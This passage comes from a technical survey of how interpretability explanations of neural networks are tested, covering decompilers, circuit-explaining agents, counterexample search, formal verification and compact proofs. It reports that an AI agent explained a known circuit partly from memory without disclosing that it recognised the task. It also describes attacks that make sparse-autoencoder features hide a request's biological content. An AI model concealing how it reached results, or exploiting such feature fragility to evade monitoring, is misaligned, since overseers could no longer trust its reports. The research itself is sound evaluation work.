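| same outputs as the original program | 41% | 73% |

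The summary of the results gives more than 30 per cent exact reproductions and more than 70 per cent equivalent programs, but these figures come from different columns. Anyone decompiling an unknown network would have only the weights, so the relevant figures are 26 per cent exact and 73 per cent equivalent.

That leaves 47 per cent of the programs with the right outputs but different code. Some differences are harmless. In one case, the decompiler wrote a function that returns a number's absolute value, where the original replaced negative numbers with zero. The input was a count, which is never negative, so both functions returned it unchanged.

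Other differences may be real errors about the steps of the computation. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the training data, about 60 per cent gave the same outputs as at least one other program, but only about 5 per cent had duplicate code. The 73 per cent figure therefore measures extensional equivalence (whether programs give the same outputs for the same inputs), and the share of faithful programs is between 26 and 73 per cent.

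The decompiler has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, and it has learned only from Tracr's output. Huang and colleagues' method avoids this restriction because it derives the program from a trained network's own weights.

General-purpose language models can now decompile written networks without special training. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's Breakout network and the rules of the game to Claude Opus 5.5 and to Astra itself. The models could analyse the weights but could not run the network. Each wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both programs ignore the bricks, because the network has no connections that respond to them. The models also reproduced weaker networks, including their mistakes.

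Results were much weaker for networks trained in the ordinary way. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games they had invented. Astra could identify from the weights where things were on the board, which a simple heat map also shows, but it mostly missed the rules, such as what each action does. Success on compiled networks therefore does not show that a model can interpret trained ones.

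### Published circuits as an answer key

Another way to test an automatic interpreter is to give it a circuit that people have already explained and compare its explanation with theirs. The circuit comes from a real language model, but the reference explanation is only the experts' best account of how it works.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 against six published circuit analyses. Two covered the indirect-object task, one in GPT-2 small and the other in Pythia-160M. The agent received each circuit and 20 example prompts, proposed a function for each part, ran experiments and revised its proposals. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones.

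The agent seemed to do fairly well, but when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude directly about the indirect-object circuit, it listed the individual heads and their functions from memory. It had not mentioned recognising the task during the experiments, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms. The explanations also did not match the published account perfectly, so an imperfect score does not prove that a model worked the answer out. If Claude did not recall a task, it could still guess an algorithm close to the published one.

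Haklay and colleagues tested how far the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its performance fell sharply once scrambled data made up more than about 70 per cent of the mixture, so it was using the results. Below that level, performance hardly changed. The agent may have compensated from memory, or the real pattern may still have been detectable in the mixed data, but the experiment doesn't show which.

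The experts' account can also be wrong or incomplete. One head in Pythia-160M had the published label "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 samples of general text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. The label might fit the sentences in the original study better. An agent scored against this label would have lost points for describing the head more accurately.

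Comparing only final answers also ignores how the agent reached them. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass scored about as well as the agent, which designed its own experiments.

Haklay and colleagues propose exchanging the weights of two heads as an alternative test that needs no published explanation. If the heads have the same function, the model's predictions should barely change. A grouping of heads scores well if exchanges within groups change the predictions less than exchanges between groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groupings scored between −0.18 and −0.28. The agent's average was above random on every task, but below the experts'.

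This measure can test whether heads belong together, but not whether the description of their function is right. Two heads that contribute almost nothing would also be easy to exchange, whatever their functions.

### Agents on circuits with known programs

Agents are less likely to explain a network from memory if it was trained to follow a little-known program. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark from 84 InterpBench circuits and left out the indirect-object task because agents might remember it. The circuits have 163 parts in total, about two each. Khan and colleagues used the RASP program to write a description of what each part does.

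An agent receives the circuit and five input-output examples. It has to describe each part, give it one of five role labels, and state the overall task. In the running-fraction network, the right labels are "indicator" for the MLP that detects x's and "aggregator" for the head that averages them.

The HyVE agent observes a part of the network, forms a hypothesis about it, and tests the hypothesis with an intervention. In one run on the running fraction, the agent noticed that the MLP's output was larger or smaller depending on whether the token was "x". It guessed that the MLP detects x's, and planned to swap activations between "x" and other tokens to see whether the output shifted accordingly. If a test refutes a hypothesis, the agent can try again, up to three times in all.

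Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models, one from mid-2025 and three from early 2026, all of which now have stronger successors:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| score for descriptions of parts | 46% | 58% | 59% | 25% |
| correct descriptions of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
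| code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The role labels are the easiest measure to do well on, because an agent that labelled every part a "mapper", the most common role, would be right 44 per cent of the time. The descriptions are more informative. Two language models graded them, and the lower grade counted.

The agents failed more often at validating hypotheses than at forming them. On a sample of 17 parts, human raters gave the three commercial models an average of 1.94 out of 2 for whether their hypotheses followed from their observations. Their plans for testing those hypotheses scored lower, and the code often failed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code calls ended in an error. Some tests ran but didn't properly test the hypothesis. For example, one agent guessed that an MLP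 detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens, then planned a test that ignored the role of earlier tokens.

The high scores for hypotheses mean only that they fitted the observations, which a false hypothesis can also do. Testing helped some models much more than others. Without the validation stage, the share of correctly described tasks fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen.

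An agent can also get the task right without investigating the network. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks, using the same underlying model for both. Each described 77 per cent of the tasks correctly, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. A correct description is therefore evidence that the agent knows what the network computes, but not that it knows how the network computes it.

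Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a ten-part circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. They derived reference descriptions from their own interventions, and three people judged the agents' answers. Claude described eight parts correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini, which had given the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, often because it assumed that a part whose activations indicated the answer also caused it. Ten parts are a small sample, but the reversal is a reason to doubt that rankings from networks with known programs hold for ordinary language models.

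## Searching for inputs on which program and network disagree

Suppose a network computes the running fraction of x's, but someone describes it with this program:

```
recent      = the current position and up to two before it
frac_recent = aggregate(recent, is_x)
```

The program outputs the fraction of x's among the last three tokens. In a string of up to three tokens, those are all the tokens so far, so the program agrees with the network. On four-token strings of "x" and "a", the final outputs differ for 14 of the 16 strings, all except "x x x x" and "a a a a".

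| string | network | program |
|---|---|---|
| x a x | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| x x x x | 1 | 1 |
| a x x x | 3/4 | 1 |
| x a a a | 1/4 | 0 |
| a a x a | 1/4 | 1/3 |

An input on which program and network disagree is a counterexample. Whether one exists depends on the declared domain, the set of inputs on which the two are claimed to agree. This program matches the network on all strings of up to three tokens built from two letters, but not on all strings of up to four. If nobody has declared a domain, a defender of the program can dismiss any counterexample as outside the intended one. Numerical outputs also need a declared tolerance. If differences of up to 0.1 count as agreement, the program fails on only 8 of the 16 four-token strings.

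Averages can hide such failures. If 99 per cent of the test strings have at most three tokens and the rest are random strings of four, the program agrees with the network on 99.1 per cent of them, with an average error of about 0.001, even though it is wrong on nearly every longer string. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that average scores for circuits can mask failures on individual inputs in the same way. Such scores can also lead researchers to pick the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same discovery method and found that the usual faithfulness score sometimes ranked a worse circuit above a better one.

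### Random samples

If a program fails on a share p of the inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss the failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure takes about 3/p tests, or about 24,000 for the counting program that failed on one input in 8,000. The tests also have to come from the whole declared domain, since three-token strings alone would never reveal the failures of the program above.

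Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, describe a failure that random tests missed. They trained small networks to answer questions about family trees and graphs (sets of points joined by arrows). They then extracted a logical formula from each network and used a checker to try to prove that the formula matched the intended rule on every graph in the domain. Of 140 training runs, 108 produced a network with no errors on the validation and test data. The checker could not prove 12 of these networks correct.

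Two of the 12 were wrong. The task was to say whether a point had exactly one outgoing arrow, or exactly two, but the learned formulas also required some point in the graph not to be red. The test graphs had not exposed this extra condition. Hara and Watanabe noticed it in the formulas and produced the errors by building graphs in which every point was red.

### Ranking inputs by divergence

A tester can learn more from a sample by sorting it by size of disagreement and studying the worst cases. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for three published circuits. The first is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The second, in the same model, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year. The third, in a small attention-only model, predicts which parameter of a Python function its documentation will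 describe next.

They tested the circuits by resampling ablation. They combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 sources of replacement activations, and for each of the million pairs they measured the KL divergence between the intact model's output probabilities and the circuit's. If the model is certain of an answer, a divergence of 14.64 means the circuit gives that answer a probability of less than one in two million.

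| circuit | mean | 99th percentile | worst | mean, matched pairs | worst, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The original studies used more closely matched pairs. For indirect objects, both sentences mentioned the same place and gift, and only the names differed. Matching greatly lowers the averages, but the worst case for the indirect-object circuit is then 15 times the mean. In one matched pair, where Jacob gives Stephen a necklace, the model correctly predicts "Stephen", but the circuit strongly favors "Jacob".

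uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the gift is romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. Six of the ten worst unmatched pairs fit this idea, but the other four involve a basketball, so romance can't be the whole explanation. In the documentation task, seven of the ten worst pairs took their replacement activations from the same function, which had a parameter called `file`. The circuit then often predicted `file`, although the function it was reading had no such parameter. This suggests that parts outside the circuit carry information that matters for the task.

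The later-year circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst unmatched cases, its top answer was the same as the model's. As one could have predicted from the task, the divergence was largest when the starting year was one like 1694, which leaves few possible answers, and the replacement activations came from a year ending in 01, which leaves nearly all of them.

Sample size limits what such a ranking can establish. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove that with 1,049 independent samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as large as the true 99th percentile with 95 per cent probability. Using the sample's 99.95th percentile to bound the true 99.9th percentile with 99.9 per cent probability takes 31,236 samples, and even then the results could be arbitrarily bad on one input in a thousand.

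### Optimising for disagreement

Ranking inputs by disagreement can only find the worst of those already sampled. An optimiser changes an input step by step in a direction that increases the disagreement. This is harder for text than for images, because an optimiser can't change a word by a small amount, as it can a pixel. For text, the search can swap words for synonyms or change the network's activations directly.

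Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied such attacks to what they call interpretable replacement networks. Besides transcoders, these include sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the residual stream from a few active units. Researchers label each unit, or feature, in words and read the labels of the active features as an account of what the model is processing.

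Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after an attack using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features common to both lists divided by the number of distinct features across both. Two lists of 20 with ten in common score 10/30, or 0.33. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, attacks that replaced one word with a synonym reduced the index to an average of 0.37 across layers, and attacks in which a language model rephrased the whole sentence reduced it to 0.13. Gemma 2 2B's sparse autoencoder was more stable, scoring 0.78 under synonym replacement and 0.54 under rephrasing.

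These changes don't prove that the replacement networks diverge from the models, because the models' own computations may have changed too. GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed in 21 per cent of the single-synonym cases. Conversely, a replacement network that always showed the same 20 features would score a perfect 1 without describing anything the model does.

In the paper's most striking example, a request about culturing a laboratory sample, the attack pushed all four features with biological labels out of the top eight. The paper introduces this as a synonym attack, but the optimiser could return any point in the region spanned by the activations of the synonym versions, and possibly no actual sentence produces the activations it found. The example shows that the feature labels are fragile near real activations, but not that rewording a request can hide its meaning.

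### Checking every input

When the domain is small enough, a tester can check every possible input. *From Constraints to Causality* (Chan, Tarraf and colleagues, 2026) translated a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as steps occur. Every value in the network is either −1 or +1, so there are only four possible inputs, and the translation matched a reference implementation on all of them.

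Even an exhaustive check shows agreement only with a particular implementation, which may differ from the description that people read. The paper defines its sign function as returning −1 for zero, but the translation and the table of results use +1. Following the written definition would reverse all four answers.

Checking every input is impractical for most networks, but sometimes a few cases cover infinitely many inputs. In a smaller experiment, Hara and Watanabe trained networks to reverse the arrows of a graph. By design, the answer for any two points could depend on only four yes-or-no facts: whether there is an arrow in each direction and whether each point is red. Checking all 16 combinations of these facts therefore shows whether the program and network agree on graphs of every size.

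Another test accepted any network that made no mistakes on eight fixed graphs of four points each. When counterexamples from failed checks were added to the training data, this test accepted all ten networks, two of which were wrong. With the exact check, adding counterexamples raised the number of correct networks from five to eight out of ten, and none of the accepted networks was wrong.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

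A solver works with the equations that define the program and the network, and does not have to run them on one input after another. The tester asks it a single question:

```
is there an input x in the domain D
such that program(x) ≠ network(x)?
```

If the solver finds such an x, it returns x as a counterexample. If it proves that the equations have no solution, the program and the network agree on the whole of D. If it runs out of time or fails to decide, the search doesn't establish whether they agree.

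In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) check whether two programs in C-RASP, the dialect of RASP that counts tokens, disagree on any input. They translate both programs into a language for systems that process endless streams of data, for which fast checkers already exist. A proof that the programs agree then covers strings of every length. For example, one program could accept strings in which more than half of all tokens are "x", and another could accept strings in which more than half of the last three are. One counterexample is "a a x x", which only the second program accepts.

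No procedure can determine for every pair of C-RASP programs whether they differ on some string, but the checker often succeeds. Jiang and colleagues used it to shorten programs. A search proposed a smaller program, the checker looked for a string on which it differed from the original, and any such string became a new test case. For balanced brackets, the loop took 21 rounds and about 70 seconds. For some more complicated languages, it found nothing within five minutes.

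A researcher could use such a check to test whether a tidied-up program still behaves like the one extracted from a network. But the check only compares the two programs, so showing that either one matches the network requires separate evidence.

### Four properties of a small circuit

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, put the network itself into the question. The first experiments used a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It had learned to choose the right closing quotation mark, single or double, and the right closing bracket, square or curly. Each task had 128 possible inputs. Somani extracted a circuit for each by zero-ablating all other connections, and checked four properties:

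| property | claim |
|---|---|
| equivalence | on every input, circuit and program choose the same answer |
| invariance | changing irrelevant parts of the input never changes the circuit's answer |
| edge necessity | for each connection in the circuit, there is an input on which removing it changes the answer |
| robustness | no small change to the final residual stream changes the answer |

The circuit's answer is whichever of the two candidate tokens has the higher score. The network could give a third token a higher score than either, and the equivalence check would still pass.

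With 128 inputs, one can establish equivalence by running them all, as Somani acknowledges. Robustness is different because it covers infinitely many possible changes. If no normalisation follows, each score is a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream, and the condition is simple:

```
lead of the chosen answer > ε × Σ |difference in weights|
```

Here ε is the largest change allowed in any one entry, and the sum runs over all entries. Suppose there are three entries, and the two answers' weights differ by 2, −1 and 0.5. The worst possible change lowers the lead by 3.5ε, so a lead of 0.07 stays positive for any ε below 0.02.

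The quotation circuit, with three connections, and the bracket circuit, with six, both passed all four checks at ε = 0.01. But when Somani retrained the network with the same design, the solver could not decide robustness for half of the inputs in each task. This happened because the formula for the normalisation step changes at certain boundaries, and the proof failed wherever a small change might cross one. Somani found no case in which the answer actually changed, and a retrained network without normalisation passed.

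In another experiment, Somani fitted programs to two circuits from earlier research, then used a solver to look for disagreements that the data had not revealed. Each program matched its circuit on every example used for fitting. To make the problem manageable, Somani had the solver compare each program with a small substitute network that imitated the circuit. For the bracket task, the solver proved that the program and the substitute agreed throughout a limited domain. For the quotation task, it found a three-symbol input on which they disagreed, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The program chose a double closing quote, while the circuit and its substitute chose a single one.

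### Networks that bypassed the installed program

Somani also replaced attention heads in the small transformer with short programs, as Hayes and colleagues had done in larger models, and then retrained the network. Ordinary retraining restored the original behaviour, but the network learned to work without the programs. In one run, its outputs were almost identical to the original network's, and removing the programs made no difference to them.

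Somani next added a penalty to make each replaced head matter individually. The computation then moved to a later head. The circuits depended on the programs only after Somani also replaced that head with a program and training suppressed these alternatives, both one at a time and together. They then passed all four checks. Good performance after retraining is therefore no evidence that a network uses the program installed in it.

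### A rebuilt model at the scale of GPT-2

For the larger experiment, Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with components that are easier to verify. Its attention function can give a position a weight of exactly zero, and its MLP layers use a function made of two straight lines. Somani then trained the model further so that all 25 normalisation steps could be removed, which raised the loss by only 0.0087.

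Somani then looked for circuits in this model that always chose the same answer as a reference program. After each attempt, the prompts used for testing became part of the data for the next search, and a fresh set replaced them:

| prompts used in the search | new test prompts | quotation circuit correct | bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
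| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The final bracket circuit was exact, but it included all 144 attention heads, so it hardly localised the behaviour. The quotation circuit had 17 connections and failed on one prompt. Both tasks require finding the opening symbol and matching its type, so Somani attributes the difference to how the model spreads the two behaviours over its parts. The difference might also come partly from the search method, since nobody ruled out a smaller exact bracket circuit.

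Somani therefore stopped looking for an exact circuit and built one. The declared domain became the 1,280 quotation prompts from the last attempt, half with each kind of quote. Somani replaced the attention patterns of two heads with programs and retrained the model. The retrained model again reached the right answers without depending on the programs.

Before this retraining, the model could already answer 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly with both heads removed, so it already had a backup route, which the retraining extended to the other 24 prompts. Somani then froze every parameter outside the two heads and trained only the weights that determine what those heads read and write. Removing the heads also removes everything this training changed, so the training could not have created another backup route.

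The final circuit has three connections, running from the token embeddings through the first MLP layer and one programmed head to the output. It passed all four checks on all 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Each connection was necessary on 640 prompts, and changing each entry of the final residual stream by up to 0.01 could not alter any answer.

The verified model is a rebuilt one. Somani does not claim that the original model's attention carried out the program, that the original had a three-connection circuit, or that the rebuilt model is correct outside the 1,280 prompts. A solver found a counterexample among short artificial strings outside the domain.

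The backup route also remains in the rebuilt model, which still answers 1,256 prompts correctly without the two programmed heads. Each connection is necessary within the isolated circuit, but the whole network can answer correctly without the program on 98 per cent of the domain. The program reproduces the circuit's answers exactly but only partly explains the network.

### Guarantees over continuous ranges

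Images allow a different kind of domain, because a pixel can change by any small amount. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits that match a network throughout a region around given images. They join the full network and a copy restricted to the circuit so that both receive the same input, then use a verifier to check whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than a set amount. The search removes one part at a time and leaves it out only if the verifier proves that no such input exists.

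They compared these circuits with ones from the same search using only sampled images:

| images | size, sampled | sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | size, certified | time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyday objects | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
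| views from a taxiing aircraft | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Size is the number of neurons for digits and the number of image filters for the rest. The certified circuits hold throughout the region by construction, so the informative result is that they needed few extra parts. Their main drawback is that they took longer to find than the sampled circuits, which took less than a second. All the networks were small image models, and a circuit that passes still lacks a program describing what it computes.

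The same technique can cover a range of replacement activations for the parts outside the circuit. Circuits found by replacing those parts with zeros or averages remained faithful over the whole range in only 33 to 63 per cent of cases.

Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can contain a removable group of parts even when no single part can be removed. Suppose three parts output the bits b, a and a, and the network combines them with XOR. The two a's cancel, so the answer is always b. Removing either a alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a correct circuit with one part. Somani's edge-necessity check has the same limitation because it removes only single connections. If the guarantee covers a wide enough range of replacement activations, however, adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. In that case, removing parts one at a time until no single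 part can be removed leaves a circuit from which no group can be removed either.

For language models, Ladner and Althoff applied a verifier to one layer at a time. They drew a region around the activations for a sentence and its variants, and asked how far a replacement network's output could be from the output of the part it imitates. An attack gives a lower bound on the largest gap by finding a gap of that size, and the verifier gives an upper bound. In GPT-2 both bounds rose in later layers, so the growing gap is not just due to a weakness of the verifier.

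Retraining the sparse autoencoder for one of GPT-2's middle layers to take the region into account cut the upper bound by about 90 per cent and reduced the average number of active features to 14. But only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the region. The regions are also still too small to link the layers into a guarantee for the whole model. For that middle layer, they would have to be about five times larger.

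*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different kind of guarantee, that a discovered circuit stays the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset. Such a circuit could still differ from the network on some input.

### What a counterexample shows

A counterexample refutes the claim of agreement over the declared domain, but there are several possible reasons for the disagreement.

When the program and network disagree, the program may be wrong. Suppose the network answers 3/4 on "a x x x", while a program that reads only the last three tokens answers 1. Testing nearby strings will show that the network also counts the first token. The program's errors follow a rule, which someone can use to repair it. An adversary who adds distinctions to a causal-scrubbing hypothesis is looking for the same kind of omission.

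The domain may be too wide. A network trained on strings of up to 50 tokens might compute the fraction correctly at those lengths and fail at 150. The program would then describe the network's behaviour well on short strings. But a researcher who narrows the domain after every counterexample can defend any program, including the last-three one. The narrower claim needs a reason that applies to more than the failed input, and a test on new inputs. Somani's practice of never treating a used test prompt as new serves this purpose.

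The network may also be unreliable on that input. If its two best answers have almost the same score, a slight disturbance can reverse them, and a program that gives one definite answer will sometimes disagree with the network for no interesting reason. The gap between the two scores helps identify such cases. In the necklace example, the circuit scored the wrong name much higher, so a near-tie can't explain the failure.

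It also helps to check whether the network can do the task on the inputs being tested. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* cautions that a circuit may score poorly on another variant of a task because the model itself is less accurate there, rather than because the model uses a different mechanism.

### When there is no counterexample

The averaging program and the one that divides two counts give the same output on every string, so no search over outputs can show which of them a network runs.

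The same problem arose with one of Hara and Watanabe's networks. The network had to decide whether a path of at most six arrows leads from one point to another. The target formula combined a path of up to four arrows with one of up to two, but the network had learned to combine them in the opposite order. The proof of equivalence is sound, but as a description of the network's steps, the target formula has the order wrong.

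To test the program's steps, a tester has to ask about them directly. For the running fraction, the tester could ask whether the activation that supposedly holds `is_x` represents the wrong value on any string. The tester could also ask whether any interchange intervention on that activation makes the program and the network disagree, as Geiger and colleagues did for their hand-built network. A proof that no such case exists would hold only for the stated match between activations and variables.

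## Deriving a network's accuracy and errors from the program

If a program captures how a network works, a reader should be able to derive from it how often the network is right, or which inputs it gets wrong. This should take far less work than running the network on every input. Testing the network on a random sample can also measure its accuracy, but doesn't explain where that accuracy comes from.

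### Predicting which sums an addition network gets wrong

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer with three attention heads that adds two five-digit numbers. There are 10 billion such sums, and training used fewer than 2 million of them. The network writes the answer from left to right, but carries come from the right, so it has to work out any carry into a digit before it writes the digits to the right of it.

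Ablations indicated that the network works out each digit in a single step, just before writing it. The three heads supply information about three neighbouring columns. With the columns numbered from the right, starting at 0, the pseudo-code is roughly:

```
for each column i, starting from the left:
    s1 = sum of the two digits in column i-1
    s2 = sum of the two digits in column i-2
    carry = 1 if s1 >= 10 or (s1 == 9 and s2 >= 10) else 0
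    answer[i] = (sum of the two digits in column i + carry) mod 10
```

Under this rule, a carry can pass through one column that adds up to 9, but not through two. In 00555 + 00445, the units add up to 10, and the tens and hundreds add up to 9 each. The carry should reach the thousands and give 01000. But the rule for the thousands digit uses only the hundreds and the tens, so it adds no carry, and the program outputs 00000.

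Quirke and Barez predicted that the network would fail on such cascades, and then found high loss on them. They didn't calculate an error rate, but their pseudo-code implies one. Two random digits add up to 9 with probability 0.1 and to 10 or more with probability 0.45. The program fails when two neighbouring columns each add up to 9 and the column on their right carries, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45, or 0.45 per cent. In a five-digit sum, this pattern can make either of two digits wrong, so the program should get 0.9 per cent of random sums wrong. If the same rule also produces the extra digit at the front of the answer, the error rate is 1.35 per cent.

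Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, put the one-layer network's accuracy at 99 per cent. This agrees only roughly with the accuracy derived from the program, because Quirke and Barez had not worked out how the network computes the first two digits of the answer.

The two papers also give different wrong answers for 555 + 446, which is 1001. The later paper gives the network's answer as 0901, whereas the 2023 pseudo-code gives 0001. Because they differ on the hundreds digit, at most one of them can be right about how the network handles a carry that passes through a 9. Checking the exact wrong answer is therefore a stricter test than checking only whether the network fails.

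Later networks mostly overcame the weakness. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models, most of them with two or three layers, on data with extra cascades, and 29 of them made fewer than 10 errors in a million questions. According to their analysis, these models mark a column as "carry" if its digits add up to 10 or more, "no carry" if 8 or less, and "undecided" if 9. An undecided column then takes its value from the column on its right.

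In one five-digit model, the parts matched to this algorithm kept 94 per cent of the accuracy when averages replaced everything else, and 62 per cent when resampled values did. A random set of the same size kept none. But the algorithm always adds correctly, so it can't predict the few mistakes the networks still make.

### Proving that a network is accurate

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, seek proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. A proof is compact if it takes less computation than running the network on every input. It consists of a procedure that calculates a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations in the procedure. Where the explanation of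 the network leaves something unspecified, the procedure must assume the worst case for accuracy.

They tried this on a transformer with one layer, one head and no MLP, which reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They trained it from 151 random seeds and reached an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. The explanation of how it works is short:

```
weight[j] = 3.44 ** number[j], scaled so that the weights add up to 1
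raise the score of number[j] in proportion to weight[j]
output the number with the highest score
```

The head attends about 3.44 times as strongly to each number as to the number one below it, and it copies what it attends to. On 19, 19, 19, 20, the correct answer, 20, gets about 53 per cent of the attention and the three 19s together get 47 per cent. The margin is narrow, so on inputs like this, small effects that the program leaves out could change the result.

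Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. Four of them show the range:

| proof | operations | guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| also group the smaller numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| the same, with cruder worst-case assumptions | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

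The second proof relies on an attention head taking a weighted average. To show that the network is right on 10, 20, 63, 5, it's enough to check simpler inputs such as 10, 10, 63, 5 and 20, 20, 63, 5. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, and the proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than running the network on every input. But this shortcut works for any network of this design, so the 95.3 per cent is little evidence that these networks attend to larger numbers.

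The third proof does depend on that claim. Because attention rises with the size of a number and hardly depends on anything else, the procedure can group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case among them each time. This shortens the proof further but lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 70.2 per cent.

The fourth proof shows how much a guarantee can depend on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two terms, which are 0 and 10 in one case and 10 and 0 in another. The lead is always 10, but adding the worst value of each term gives 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the part that the two terms share into one of them before looking for the worst case, which doubled the guarantee for the same network and explanation.

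The guarantee also depended on how well the explanation fitted the network. Some proofs assumed that attention depended only on the size of the numbers. Among proofs of the same type that made this assumption, guarantees tended to be higher for networks that came closer to meeting it. In the clearest case, the fit explained 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee between networks.

The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. When Gross and colleagues simplified the product of these matrices, the error was small. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but the worst-case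 bound is 1 because the errors could all have the same sign.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. The problem is probably worse in networks with many layers, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that scaling compact proofs to much larger models is an open problem.

### Testing rival explanations of the same network

In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example, the two research teams with contradictory explanations had both studied group operations. A mathematical group is a set of actions that can be chained and undone, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as both together. (Modular addition, the task behind the dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms, is a simpler case.) Each neuron adds a number for the first input to a number for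 the second, applies ReLU, and raises or lowers the score of every possible answer.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and converts the product back into a reordering. It did not work out how sums and ReLUs carry out the multiplication. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) recreated the set-up and concluded instead that each neuron sorts the reorderings into blocks, called cosets. A typical block contains every reordering that moves the second object to fourth place. The neuron's sum is near zero when the right answer lies in one particular block, and otherwise the neuron favours answers outside that block.

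Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, point out that this leaves too much open. The sum might also be near zero for many other pairs of inputs, in which case the network would perform badly. They found a structure that both earlier accounts had missed. The matrices in question shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. In the main example, there are five evenly spaced vectors, and reordering the five objects reorders the vectors in the same way. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of vectors, and together these neurons do the following:

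```
for each pair (b, b') of vectors in the set:
    strength = ReLU(b · X a − a · Y b')
    for each possible answer z:
        score[z] = score[z] − (b · Z b') × strength
```

X, Y and Z are the matrices for the two inputs and the possible answer, and `a` is a fixed vector. The scheme works by subtraction. For the right answer, but not for wrong ones, the pairs that would cause the largest deductions are exactly those with zero strength, so those deductions don't occur.

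This description is precise enough to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. In an idealised network, the scores depend only on how a possible answer differs from the right one, so a single run covers all 14,400 pairs of inputs. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones, and counts the pairs for which the right answer's lead is larger than this bound. A false explanation can lower the proven minimum but can never raise it above the true accuracy.

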